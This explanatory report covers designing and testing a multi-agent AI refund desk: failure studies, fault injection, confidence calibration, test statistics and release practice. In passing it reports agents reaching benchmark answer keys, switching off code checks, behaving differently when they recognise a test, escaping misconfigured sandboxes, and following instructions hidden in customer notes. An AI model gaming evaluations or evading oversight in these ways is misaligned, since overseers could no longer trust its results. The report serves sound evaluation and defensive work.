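The 60 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to the refund desk, because two agents that can only grant or refuse a claim always agree when both are wrong. The retailer needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong on the claims that the policy agent gets wrong, which it can measure on past requests with known answers.

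### What fails in multi-agent systems

The best-known collection of failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They analysed 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems, which failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Expert annotators helped define 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Example at the refund desk |
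|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | The orchestrator repeats a lookup it has already done |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | The payments agent gets an unclear finding and pays without asking |
| Verification | about 24% | A reviewing agent approves a refund on the wrong order |

The experts' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Within the verification category, the most common failure was a check that reached the wrong answer, at 9.1 per cent of all failures. Proceeding without asking for clarification accounted for 6.8 per cent, and ignoring another agent's input for only 1.9 per cent.

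These shares describe what annotators saw in the traces, and some of it may be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to both successful and failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of successful traces and 59 per cent of failed ones. A retailer that eliminated repetition might save some money without preventing any wrong refunds.

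The categories also assume that the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private and work for different people. Some of the original failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur there, but new ones can. If a customer's AI agent doesn't mention the $120 in store credit, it may be serving her faithfully while causing the retailer to issue the wrong refund. The desk can't fix that by improving its own handoffs, so it has to look up the credit itself.

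### Does the arrangement matter?

Cemri and colleagues compared systems that differed in many ways at once, so their failure rates don't show whether the arrangement of the agents caused the failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same across arrangements. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on six benchmarks that included web browsing, financial analysis, office work and software engineering.

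The best result was an 80.8 per cent improvement over a single agent, with centrally coordinated agents on financial analysis. The worst was a 70 per cent decline, with independent agents on planning in a game. These changes are relative, so if a single agent scored 40 per cent, the multi-agent system would score about 72 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

Agents can work on separate parts of a financial analysis at the same time, but each step of a plan depends on the one before. On the planning tasks, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Teams were also at a disadvantage on tasks with many tools, and tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already scored above 45 per cent.

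Kim, Gu and colleagues found that, by their measure, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. They attribute the difference to the coordinator, which can intercept a mistake before it reaches the final output. The refund desk's orchestrator provides this benefit only if it checks findings instead of just forwarding them.

The equal computing budget makes the comparison fair but puts teams at a disadvantage, since each agent gets only a share. A retailer willing to pay for more computation might lose less by using a team. The statistical model behind these findings explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of configurations that weren't used to fit it.

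The study compares arrangements of agents rather than commercial products, so it doesn't show whether LangGraph contains errors better than CrewAI. The two have different defaults for what the next agent sees, so the retailer would have to run the same model, prompts and claims under both to find out.

### Structured handoffs

A natural remedy for lost information is to replace free text with a form. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a version of this with three agents in sequence. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the task after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. The test used 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and school exams, and eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper names two different versions).

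Barrak compared a simple pipeline, which passed on the question and the current answer, with one that used a structured handoff and recorded each stage. The structured version did better in 17 of 24 comparisons, the same in two and worse in five. Its results ranged from 2.28 percentage points worse to 36.22 points better.

Three copies of Claude made the largest gain, rising from 61 to 98 per cent on the programming questions, but the handoff probably contributed little to it. In the structured pipelines, Claude was already right on 96 per cent of those questions as the planner, which goes first and so receives no handoff. Claude working alone scored 54 per cent on them. Something else must have changed at the first step, perhaps the prompt or the way the software read the answers.

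Later agents did help when the first agent was weak. GPT-4o, as planner, got about 60 per cent of the exam questions right. Adding two more copies of GPT-4o raised the pipeline's final score to 77 per cent, and adding Claude and Gemini instead raised it to 91 per cent. Gemini alone scored 92 per cent. Across the three sets of questions, the best structured pipeline beat the best single model by at most about one percentage point, but structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model runs.

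Forms can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) analysed a multi-agent system that ran on a small Qwen model and had to describe its team in a fixed format. Format errors made up 22 to 57 per cent of its failures, depending on the benchmark. Software that forces a model's output to match a schema removes most of these errors, but it can't add a field that the schema lacks. A handoff form with boxes only for the order number, the rule and the amount would omit the customer's store credit, just as the free-text summary did.

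Ordinary software can check the entries in a form before any refund is paid, which is a stronger reason to use structured handoffs at the refund desk than Barrak's results. The form should also include the customer's original message, in case it contains details the designers didn't provide fields for.

### Mixed models

If agents with the same model share blind spots, the retailer could use models from different companies, though evidence that this helps is limited. Among the structured pipelines that Barrak tabulates, no mixed one was more accurate than three copies of Gemini on any of the three sets of questions, although some came close at a lower cost. Among the simple pipelines, one mixed team beat three copies of Gemini on the logic questions by 1.4 percentage points.

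Voting doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, because the weaker models outvoted the better ones.

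A second model may still catch some errors, and the retailer can measure how many. But the retailer would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as a database query that compares the refund with the price paid. The query doesn't interpret the policy, so it won't repeat the policy agent's mistakes.

### A final check against the original request

Cemri and colleagues improved some of their systems by adding verification and clarifying the agents' roles. Verification needs to use the original request, not another agent's summary. In the store credit case, a reviewer could notice the $120 by comparing the $240 refund with the customer's own message, but not from the summary "customer wants refund". The check must also run before `issue_refund` to prevent the loss.

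The checker can also spoil right answers. Barrak counted how often each critic did this and how often it repaired wrong ones. His percentages match the number of exam questions if they are shares of all answers, right and wrong. On that reading, GPT-4o as critic repaired 41 of 789 answers and spoiled seven. Claude repaired 16 of 526 and spoiled ten, so it was hardly worth using. The damage could be much greater in the simple pipelines. Gemini alone got 99 per cent of the programming questions right, but two Gemini agents followed by GPT-4o got only 72 per cent.

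A checker's habit of changing right answers to wrong ones matters most when the system is already good. Suppose the refund desk gets 10 of its 1,000 daily requests wrong, and a checker corrects six of them but also overturns 1 per cent of the 990 right decisions, or about ten (invented figures). The desk then makes about four more errors a day than it would without the checker. The retailer can avoid this by letting the checker hold decisions but not change them, which would leave staff about 16 to review each day.

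### One agent, or a fixed workflow

The desk's work is sequential, it uses several tools, and a single agent could probably do it well. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams did worse under those conditions, so the retailer should ask why it has four agents.

Permissions may be a reason to split work between agents, though accuracy is unlikely to be one. A single agent that reads customers' messages and can also call `issue_refund` can act directly on an instruction hidden in a delivery note. If separate agents do these jobs, the one that reads the note can't issue refunds, but it can still pass the instruction on.

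A fixed workflow keeps that separation without an orchestrator. The retailer's code calls the intake, policy and payments steps in order, gives each step only its own tools, and passes the customer's message to all of them. This leaves one route to test instead of 363. But unusual requests, such as exchanging one item and getting a partial refund on another, don't fit the workflow and have to go to a person.

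The fixed workflow looks like the better starting point for a refund desk. No study cited here has compared the three designs on refunds, but the retailer can compare them by running the same model on the same past requests under each design. If the orchestrator costs more and makes no fewer errors, the retailer should drop it.

### Injecting faults into the whole desk

Whichever design the retailer chooses, it has to find out what happens when a part fails. The previous section described injecting faults into the tool calls of single agents. To test the whole system, testers also have to break the connections between agents.

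First, they assemble the whole desk as configured for release and connect it to test copies of the order database, payment service and mail server. This closed copy is called a sandbox. Then they run claims with known answers without introducing any faults, to see what errors the desk makes anyway. Finally, they repeat the same claims with one fault at a time. If they introduced two at once and the desk paid the wrong customer, they wouldn't know which fault was responsible.

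| Fault | What the tester does | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reply | Delays the policy agent's finding until the orchestrator has given up | The claim waits or goes to a person | The orchestrator sends it to payments without a finding |
| Corrupted output | Changes "half refund allowed" to "full refund allowed" | A check against the policy stops the payment | The customer gets $240 instead of $120 |
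| Contradictory tool result | Makes one lookup show the order as delivered and the next as still in transit | An agent looks again or asks staff | An agent picks one result and says nothing |
| Missing agent | Switches off the policy agent | Refunds stop and lookups continue | The orchestrator decides the policy itself |

Testing each of the 40 claims five times with each of the four faults, and five times without a fault, takes 1,000 runs. The testers sort the results by what happened to the fault. Here are invented results for the 200 runs with a corrupted finding.

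| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repaired: the customer gets the right refund | 120 |
| Contained: no money moves and a person takes over | 50 |
| Passed on: one wrong refund | 24 |
| Amplified: a wrong refund, and a false note in the customer's record that affects later claims | 6 |

The desk prevented harm in 170 of the 200 runs (85 per cent). If the policy agent makes this mistake on 20 claims a day, about three will lead to a wrong refund. The six amplified runs deserve attention first because the harm they cause continues after the run ends.

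Testers can't rely on error messages to sort these outcomes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal, and that language models used as judges gave conflicting explanations of why a run had failed. At the refund desk, the testers should compare the payment ledger, outgoing emails and customer records with the correct result.

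An injected fault may also be easier to catch than a natural one. When a tester changes "half" to "full", the rest of the policy agent's message may still argue for half. When the agent makes the mistake itself, it usually gives a plausible reason, and the next agent is more likely to accept the mistake. Testers should therefore save agents' own errors from earlier runs and insert those as well.

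### Writing the rules as contracts

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, March 2026) proposes a way to automate much of this. It expresses each rule as what it calls a contract, a yes-or-no condition that software can check against the trace.

A step contract applies to a single step. For example, only the payments agent may call `issue_refund`, and the amount may not exceed the price paid minus earlier refunds. A trace contract applies to a sequence of steps. For example, the desk must read the policy before it pays, and it must make progress. To measure progress, the software adds up the unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. If the total doesn't fall within a set number of steps and the run hasn't ended, the agents are probably passing the claim back and forth. When a run breaks a contract, the software records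 the first step that broke it, so staff know where to start looking for the cause.

Paduraru and colleagues then inject faults into outside services, document retrieval and shared memory. A fault counts as contained if the system detects it within a set number of steps, responds within a further set number, and still satisfies every relevant contract at the end:

containment rate = faults that meet all these conditions / faults injected.

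By this definition, a run that ends harmlessly by luck doesn't count as contained. Suppose that in 10 of the 170 harmless runs above, no agent or check noticed the corrupted finding, and the payments agent refunded the right amount only because the customer had named it in her message. The containment rate is then 160/200, or 80 per cent. Paduraru and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval, which here would run from about 74 to 85 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because five runs of the same claim tend to turn out alike.

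The containment rate is reliable only if the contracts are complete. Suppose the software retries a refund after a timeout and pays the customer twice. Because it detected the timeout and responded, the fault still counts as contained unless a contract forbids two refunds for one claim.

The proposal also includes a search for combinations of faults. Each change to the environment gets a score based on the number of words altered, the number of faults triggered and how badly they corrupt the data. A program then looks for the lowest-scoring set of changes that breaks a contract. For the refund desk, this search could follow the single-fault tests, since a late reply and a stale order record may each be harmless alone but cause a failure together.

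Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments and say a full empirical study is ongoing. Their paper therefore can't show whether contracts catch more faults than the checks a careful team would write anyway, or how many false alarms contracts raise. The methods it combines are older. Engineers already monitor ordinary software against formal rules and inject faults into live services to test them. The retailer can reasonably borrow the definitions, but it should count the faults its own contracts miss.

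### Checking the test environment

A sandbox protects the public only if the agents inside it cannot reach outside systems. In 2026, agents under test reached the systems of real organisations because the test environments were misconfigured. Testers therefore need to test the sandbox's isolation before running any agent in it.

The refund desk's 2,000 past requests contain real customers' email addresses, so a test with a working `send_email` could tell 2,000 people that they are getting a refund. The testers should replace the addresses and connect the tool to a mail server that delivers nothing. Then one of them should try to get out of the sandbox by opening an outside website, sending an email to her own account, and calling the live payment service with the test password. If any of these attempts succeeds, the testers should delay testing. She should repeat the attempts after every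 change to the environment, and a monitor outside the sandbox should check for unexpected traffic during the runs.

Telling agents to stay inside a sandbox is no substitute for blocking their access to the outside, because agents with working tools use them in ways nobody planned. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

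### From simulation to live requests

A sandbox can't reproduce everything customers do, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. The retailer could begin with simulated customers and then use past requests. Next, it could run the desk on live requests without letting it act, while clerks make the real decisions and staff compare them with the desk's. The desk would issue real refunds only after these stages, perhaps for 50 requests a day of up to $50 each (invented limits). Even if every refund were wrong and the software paid each one twice, the retailer would lose $5,000 a day, the most it allows a single fault to cost before someone notices.

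Each stage should last long enough to reveal the faults it is meant to catch. If an error occurs at random in one request in 500, ten days at 50 requests a day give a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and 30 days give 95 per cent. The desk returns to an earlier stage whenever it adopts a new model or changes the handoffs.

Some faults won't appear at this scale however long the retailer waits. The batch error occurs only when the payment service fails with hundreds of refunds in progress, and a desk that handles 50 requests a day never has that many. The retailer has to keep testing for it in the sandbox at full volume.

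## How well can failures be predicted before release?

Before the refund desk goes live, the retailer wants to know how likely the desk is to get each refund right, so that staff can take over the doubtful claims. It also wants to know how many failures to expect in a month of real use. An agent can supply the forecast for a single claim by stating how confident it is in its decision. The monthly forecast has to come from the retailer's test results, and its accuracy depends on how closely the tests match real customers.

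### Scoring an agent's confidence

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence an agent states and how often it is right. In an invented example, an agent assesses 100 refund claims, states 82 per cent confidence on each and gets 82 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its stated confidence does not help staff choose which claims to check, because it is the same for every claim. If they have time to check 20, they have to pick them at random, and on average they will find 3.6 of the 18 errors.

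Another agent also gets 82 of 100 claims right. It states 90 per cent confidence on 80 claims and gets 72 of them right, and states 50 per cent on the other 20 and gets 10 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but staff can use its confidence levels to choose which 20 claims to check. They find 10 errors and miss the 8 among the other 80 claims.

The agents differ in discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. Testers measure it by pairing every right claim with every wrong one. The score, called AUROC, is the share of these pairs in which the right claim had the higher confidence, with each tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The agent that always states 82 per cent scores 0.5. The other has 82 × 18 = 1,476 pairs, of which 720 are in the right order and 676 are ties, so it scores (720 + 338) /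 1,476, or 0.72. The formula in the preprint by Rabanser and colleagues gives no credit for ties, so it would give this agent 0.49. Agents that state round numbers produce many ties, so the retailer should check how its software counts them.

To measure calibration, testers group the claims by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the second agent had stated 95 and 75 per cent instead of 90 and 50, its calibration error would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09. Its discrimination would still be 0.72, and staff would still check the same 20 claims.

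The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant agent scores 0.82 × 0.18² + 0.18 × 0.82² = 0.148, and the more useful one scores 0.122. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain, the score breaks down into three parts:

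Brier score = calibration term − resolution + p(1 − p),

where p is the overall success rate, and resolution measures how far the success rates of the groups differ from p. Both agents have a calibration term of zero and the same p(1 − p), which is 0.148. The whole difference of 0.026 is resolution.

The last term makes Brier scores hard to compare between systems. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time and reports 99 per cent confidence every time scores 0.0099. That score looks excellent, but the agent's confidence is useless for choosing what to review because it never varies.

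### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Here are the Princeton study's confidence results for its 15 agents, combined across customer service and general research tasks. Higher is better for all three measures, because the calibration error and the Brier score are each subtracted from 1.

| Measure | Lowest agent | Average of 15 | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
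| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models do particularly well. Discrimination has improved on the customer service tasks in tau-bench but has mostly worsened on GAIA. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80 per cent of tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the tasks it failed.

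An agent with 80 per cent accuracy that stated 80 per cent confidence on every task would get a Brier score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. The most accurate agent scored 0.81. By the same calculation, 12 of the 15 agents scored worse than if they had stated their own average success rate every time. This comparison slightly disadvantages the agents, because nobody knows that rate before testing. But the retailer will know it after testing, so an agent's confidence is worth collecting only if it predicts failures better than that rate does.

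Studies of programming agents show more overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were new at the start of the year on 100 longer programming tasks. A second agent, running the same model as the agent that wrote the code, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. When reviewing finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 per cent chance of success on average, but the actual success rate was 35 per cent. The average estimate was 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 61 per cent for Claude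 Opus 4.5, and their actual success rates were 22 and 27 per cent.

These tasks were hard, which makes overconfidence look worse. An agent that always predicts a 75 per cent chance of success is far too confident if it succeeds a third of the time, but would be too cautious if it handled refunds and got 99 per cent right. The discrimination results are more worrying because they don't depend on difficulty in this way. The three models scored from 0.51 to 0.58 when they made their estimates after reviewing the finished code, and slightly better, from 0.53 to 0.64, when they made them before any code existed. This may be because a plausible-looking solution is reassuring even when it is wrong, but with only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance.

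Tracking the models' confidence during a run didn't help much in predicting failure either. Claude's confidence fell during 97 per cent of runs and GPT's during 71 per cent, but it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A rule that stopped any run with falling confidence would have stopped most of the successful runs.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, as it should, but the difference was not statistically significant. For GPT, it fell equally on both, so the prompt only made the model more pessimistic overall.

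A retailer can get the same effect without another prompt by recalibrating. When the agent states 95 per cent, the retailer replaces that figure with how often the agent was right in tests when it stated 95 per cent. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01 with a version of this method. But with discrimination of 0.58, the recalibrated forecasts must mostly be close to the average success rate, which makes the agent much like the one that always states 82 per cent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the confidence figures from three prompting methods can help to rank cases but should not be treated as probabilities without recalibration.

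In newer experiments, Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs, so a tester should score confidence separately at each stage where someone might act on it.

### Handing doubtful claims to people

The retailer can set a confidence threshold and send claims below it to reviewers. For the second agent above, a threshold of 90 per cent lets 80 per cent of claims through, and the agent gets 10 per cent of those wrong. Raising the threshold usually lets fewer errors through but gives reviewers more claims to read.

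The agent has to state its confidence before `issue_refund` runs. Princeton researchers asked for it at the end of each task, which is fine for research but too late to stop a refund. The estimate should also cover the whole claim. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent estimate at every step the chance that the task will eventually succeed, since several different actions may be reasonable at any one step. The paper uses 50 per cent when the agent gives no estimate, but the retailer would do better to send such a claim to a person.

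Multiplying the confidence of separate agents doesn't give a reliable estimate of the whole system's chance of success. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that each succeed half the time, each with a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50 per cent. Multiplying the forecasts gives 25 per cent, but the true chance that both steps succeed is 50 per cent if they always succeed on the same occasions, and zero if they never do.

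A single confidence number also doesn't show why the agent is unsure, and the software's next step should depend on the reason. If a customer owns two coffee machines and hasn't said which one broke, the intake agent should ask her. If the policy doesn't mention refurbished machines, asking her won't help and the claim should go to staff. The retailer can have the agent give both a number and a reason from a short list, then test whether the reasons are right.

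Ordinary categories, such as payment method, may predict failure better than an agent's confidence does. Suppose the developers try the desk on 2,000 past requests and it gets 20 wrong. Forty of the requests were orders paid partly by gift card, and these account for 12 of the errors. If staff handled all gift-card orders, they would take on 2 per cent of requests and remove 60 per cent of the errors. If they instead reviewed the 40 requests where the agent was least confident, and its confidence predicted errors barely better than chance, they would find only a little more than 2 per cent of the errors.

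The retailer has to confirm the pattern on other requests. If the developers compare 50 categories, a few will look bad by accident.

### What a clean test says about rare failures

Suppose the desk completes 300 test runs without a serious failure. If the runs are independent and the true rate of serious failure is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, which testers call the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this limit.

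| Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures this allows at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in ten days |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 in 200 days |

The desk may well be much better than the limit. The tests just can't show it.

In its risk assessment, the retailer expected an email to disclose a customer's address once in 200 days. To support that figure by testing alone, it would need 600,000 runs without a disclosure, which is as many requests as it receives in 600 days. Removing addresses from `look_up_order` is a far better use of the money. The 50 simulated outages in the test plan are also weak evidence by themselves, because software that suspends refunds correctly in all 50 could still fail to do so in up to 5.8 per cent of outages.

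The limit matters for common errors too. The plan allows 20 wrong refunds in 2,000, or 1 per cent. A desk that gets 20 wrong could have a true error rate of about 1.45 per cent, which would cost $870 a day against a budget of $600. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is within 1 per cent, the retailer would have to allow no more than 12 wrong refunds in the test.

Repeating the test until the desk passes weakens the result further. A desk with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the developers make five changes that leave this rate the same, and run 300 new tests after each, the chance that at least one version passes is 22 per cent. The retailer should therefore record every attempt, including the failures.

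These calculations assume independent runs, but testers often run each claim several times. Suppose they run 60 claims five times each, for 300 runs in total. If a claim nearly always turns out the same way, its four extra runs add little, and the upper limit stays close to the 4.9 per cent for 60 runs. The retailer would learn more about rare failures by using the 300 runs on different claims. Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency.

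NIST's document AI 800-3 describes a statistical model that estimates both how much results vary between test questions and how uncertain the overall score is. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

No statistical method can correct for claims that are missing from the sample. If a tenth of live requests come from customers' AI agents and the desk mishandles 5 per cent of those, it will fail five times a day. A test set taken from the years before such agents existed would contain no requests of this kind. Deliberate attacks are even harder to predict. If 500 attempts at extracting another customer's details fail, the testers know only that those attempts don't work. Real attackers will keep trying others and will repeat whichever one succeeds.

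### When the agent can find the answers

Test results also mislead when an agent can reach the answer key. On GAIA, agents could reach it through the answer file and through websites that host copies of the benchmark. The software gave the agent only the question from that file, but the agent could open the folder that held it. When Princeton checked its software, it also found and closed a third route. The file paths of attachments included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which benchmark it was working on.

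The same check also found faults that lowered scores. The agents had failed every task that involved a spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. A team that checks only results that seem too good would have missed this.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of past tests at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that agents had looked up solutions online, switched off the checks meant to test their code, and crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Such shortcuts accounted for at least 0.3 per cent of the records on two public benchmarks and at least 4.8 per cent on an internal security benchmark. A few tenths of a per cent hardly affect a comparison between two models, but they matter to a retailer whose error budget is 1 per cent.

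The refund desk's test data can also leak the answers. The 2,000 past requests have already been decided, so the order database may show "refunded $240, approved by Dana" on the order the agent looks up. The agent can then copy the decision without reading the policy. Before each test, the retailer has to restore the order record to its state on the day the customer wrote and remove any notes that clerks added later.

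Developers can also leak answers. If they adjust the prompts until the desk handles 2,000 claims correctly, its results on those claims no longer predict how it will handle new ones. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guidance, which comes from bodies in nine countries and the European Union, suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of test items to adjust a system and keeping the rest for the final test. The retailer receives 1,000 requests a day, so it has enough past claims to set aside a separate 2,000 that no developer sees.

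### Graders with the same blind spots

A language model that grades the runs may make the same mistakes as the model that produced them. Suppose the policy agent gets 20 of the 2,000 claims wrong, mostly by misreading dates, and the grader misreads 10 of those claims in the same way. The retailer then sees only 10 errors and estimates the desk's error rate at half its true value.

The International Network recommends checking automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample. The sample must be large when errors are rare. If staff regrade 200 of the runs that the grader passed and find one mistake, the best estimate is about 10 hidden errors in 2,000. But the upper limit is about 2.4 per cent, or 47 errors, so the desk might fall far short of its pass mark. The fixed checks recommended earlier for refund amounts avoid this problem.

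### Models that recognise a test

The International Network warns that a model may behave differently when something in its context suggests a test. It adds that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching the traces for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation" will find only some cases.

The retailer's test environment could contain clues that it is a test: order numbers such as TEST-0041, customers called Jane Doe, email addresses ending in example.com, and a clock that always shows the same morning. The testers can replace these with realistic values and run the same claims with both versions. If the desk follows the $200 rule more strictly when the order number starts with TEST, they have evidence that its good results depend partly on that clue. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the desk ignores such clues, because the realistic version may still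 contain some the testers haven't noticed.

During the release stage in which the desk runs alongside the clerks, the retailer can compare the desk's error rate on real claims with its error rate in the sandbox. A much higher rate on real claims would suggest that the sandbox results are misleading.

### Customers played by a model

A simulated customer can be easier to deal with than a real one. It tends to answer the question it is asked and stay until the end, while real customers send a blurred photo, answer a different question, or come back two days later.

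The retailer can measure part of this difference and correct for it. Suppose the desk gets 0.5 per cent of claims wrong when the customer gives her order number at the start, and 3 per cent when she doesn't (invented figures). If a tenth of the simulated customers leave it out, the overall error rate is 0.75 per cent and the desk passes. If three tenths of real customers leave it out, the rate is 1.25 per cent and the desk should have failed. Staff can estimate the real proportion by reading a few hundred past messages, then weight the test results to match. Weighting can't correct for behaviour that the simulation never produces, which is another reason to use real messages wherever possible.

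### Reporting what the tests support

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 sets out practices for automated tests of language models. NIST published it in January 2026 for comment until 31 March, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't answer every question about a system.

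Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls the draft a solid foundation but objects that it concentrates on what a model can do. The draft presents repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, and it doesn't recommend collecting the agent's stated confidence. The researchers who ran the reliability study wrote the comment, so they are recommending their own measures. Even so, a retailer that followed only the draft would not learn whether its agent can flag doubtful claims.

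The draft also says evaluators should qualify their claims. For example, a good report would state that version 14 of the desk got 18 of 2,000 past claims wrong, that the claims dated from March to August and were all in English, that none came from a customer's AI agent, and that two earlier versions had failed the same test. A manager would learn much less from "the desk is 99 per cent accurate". The International Network would add the model version, the company hosting the model, the settings and the complete logs to the report, so that someone else could repeat the test.

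### Releasing exactly the tested version

These results describe one configuration, which includes the prompts, tools and other parts listed earlier, plus the policy text and the company hosting the model. Developers can store the configuration's files together and calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any file changes. The release software then starts the desk only if the fingerprint matches the one on the signed test report.

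Pinning a version means naming it exactly, so that it can't change until someone edits the configuration. This matters most for the model, because suppliers often offer a general name that always points to the latest version, alongside names for particular versions. If the retailer uses the general name, its desk could switch to a version the retailer hasn't tested.

A model can behave differently even when its name is pinned. The International Network notes that hosts may serve the same model with different context lengths or with less precise arithmetic, which saves money but can change the results, and that configuration errors can degrade a model unnoticed. Suppliers also retire old versions, so the retailer needs to know the retirement date and start testing a replacement well before then.

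The staged release described earlier also tests the retailer's forecast. With an expected error rate of 1 per cent, 30 days at 50 requests a day should produce about 15 errors. Anything from 8 to 23 would be consistent with that rate. If staff find 40, the pre-release tests have missed something, and the retailer should find out what before it adds more requests, even if it could afford the refunds.

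Before fully replacing an old version, the retailer can send 5 per cent of requests to the new one and the rest to the old one. Customers in both groups then write in the same week about the same products, so comparing them is fairer than comparing this month with last month. The old version has to stay ready to handle all requests again.

### When to test again

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. The retailer's suite would include the boundary amounts, the repeated payment tests and every failure that staff have found and repaired. A perfect score shows that old faults haven't returned, but it doesn't predict the error rate on new claims, because developers see these tests constantly. A major change therefore also needs to be tested on claims that nobody has used before.

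| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version or new host | Everything, including the confidence threshold |
| Edited prompt or tool definition | The regression suite, and every failure the edited part could cause |
| Update to the payment service | Amounts in the ledger, repeated calls and outages |
| New refund policy | A corrected answer key, then past claims under the new rules |
| New products, languages or kinds of customer | A fresh sample of those claims |
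| No known change | The regression suite, once a week |

The weekly run is there for changes that nobody announces. Princeton likewise recommends testing at regular intervals to detect silent degradation.

Live monitoring also catches changes in the customers. If staff audit 50 random decisions a day, they would find about seven mistakes in two weeks at the normal error rate. If the retailer investigates whenever they find 14 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1 per cent of two-week periods and will detect a tripling of the error rate 96 per cent of the time. By then, the desk will have made about 420 wrong refunds instead of 140.

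The retailer therefore also needs signals that don't require anyone to read the cases. The software can track the share of claims granted, the average refund, the number of tool calls per run and the share of claims sent to staff. If the desk normally grants 70 per cent of its 1,000 daily claims, chance alone will rarely move the rate by more than 3 percentage points, so a jump to 80 per cent stands out within a day. The jump may have an ordinary cause, such as a faulty batch of kettles, but staff still have to check because a misread policy would have the same effect.

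## Can an action be traced to its cause and to a responsible person?

When staff find a wrong refund, they need to know which step caused it, so that developers can repair the right part. They also need to know who authorised the agent that paid it, so that someone answers for the loss. Reid and colleagues call the first causal attribution and the second principal attribution, where a principal is the person or body an agent acts for. The retailer can succeed at one without the other because they depend on different records.

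### Following one wrong refund back

The customer with the cracked coffee machine mentioned in her message that a shop assistant had already given her $120 in store credit for it. The desk owed her another $120 but paid her $240, and an accountant noticed the error a month later.

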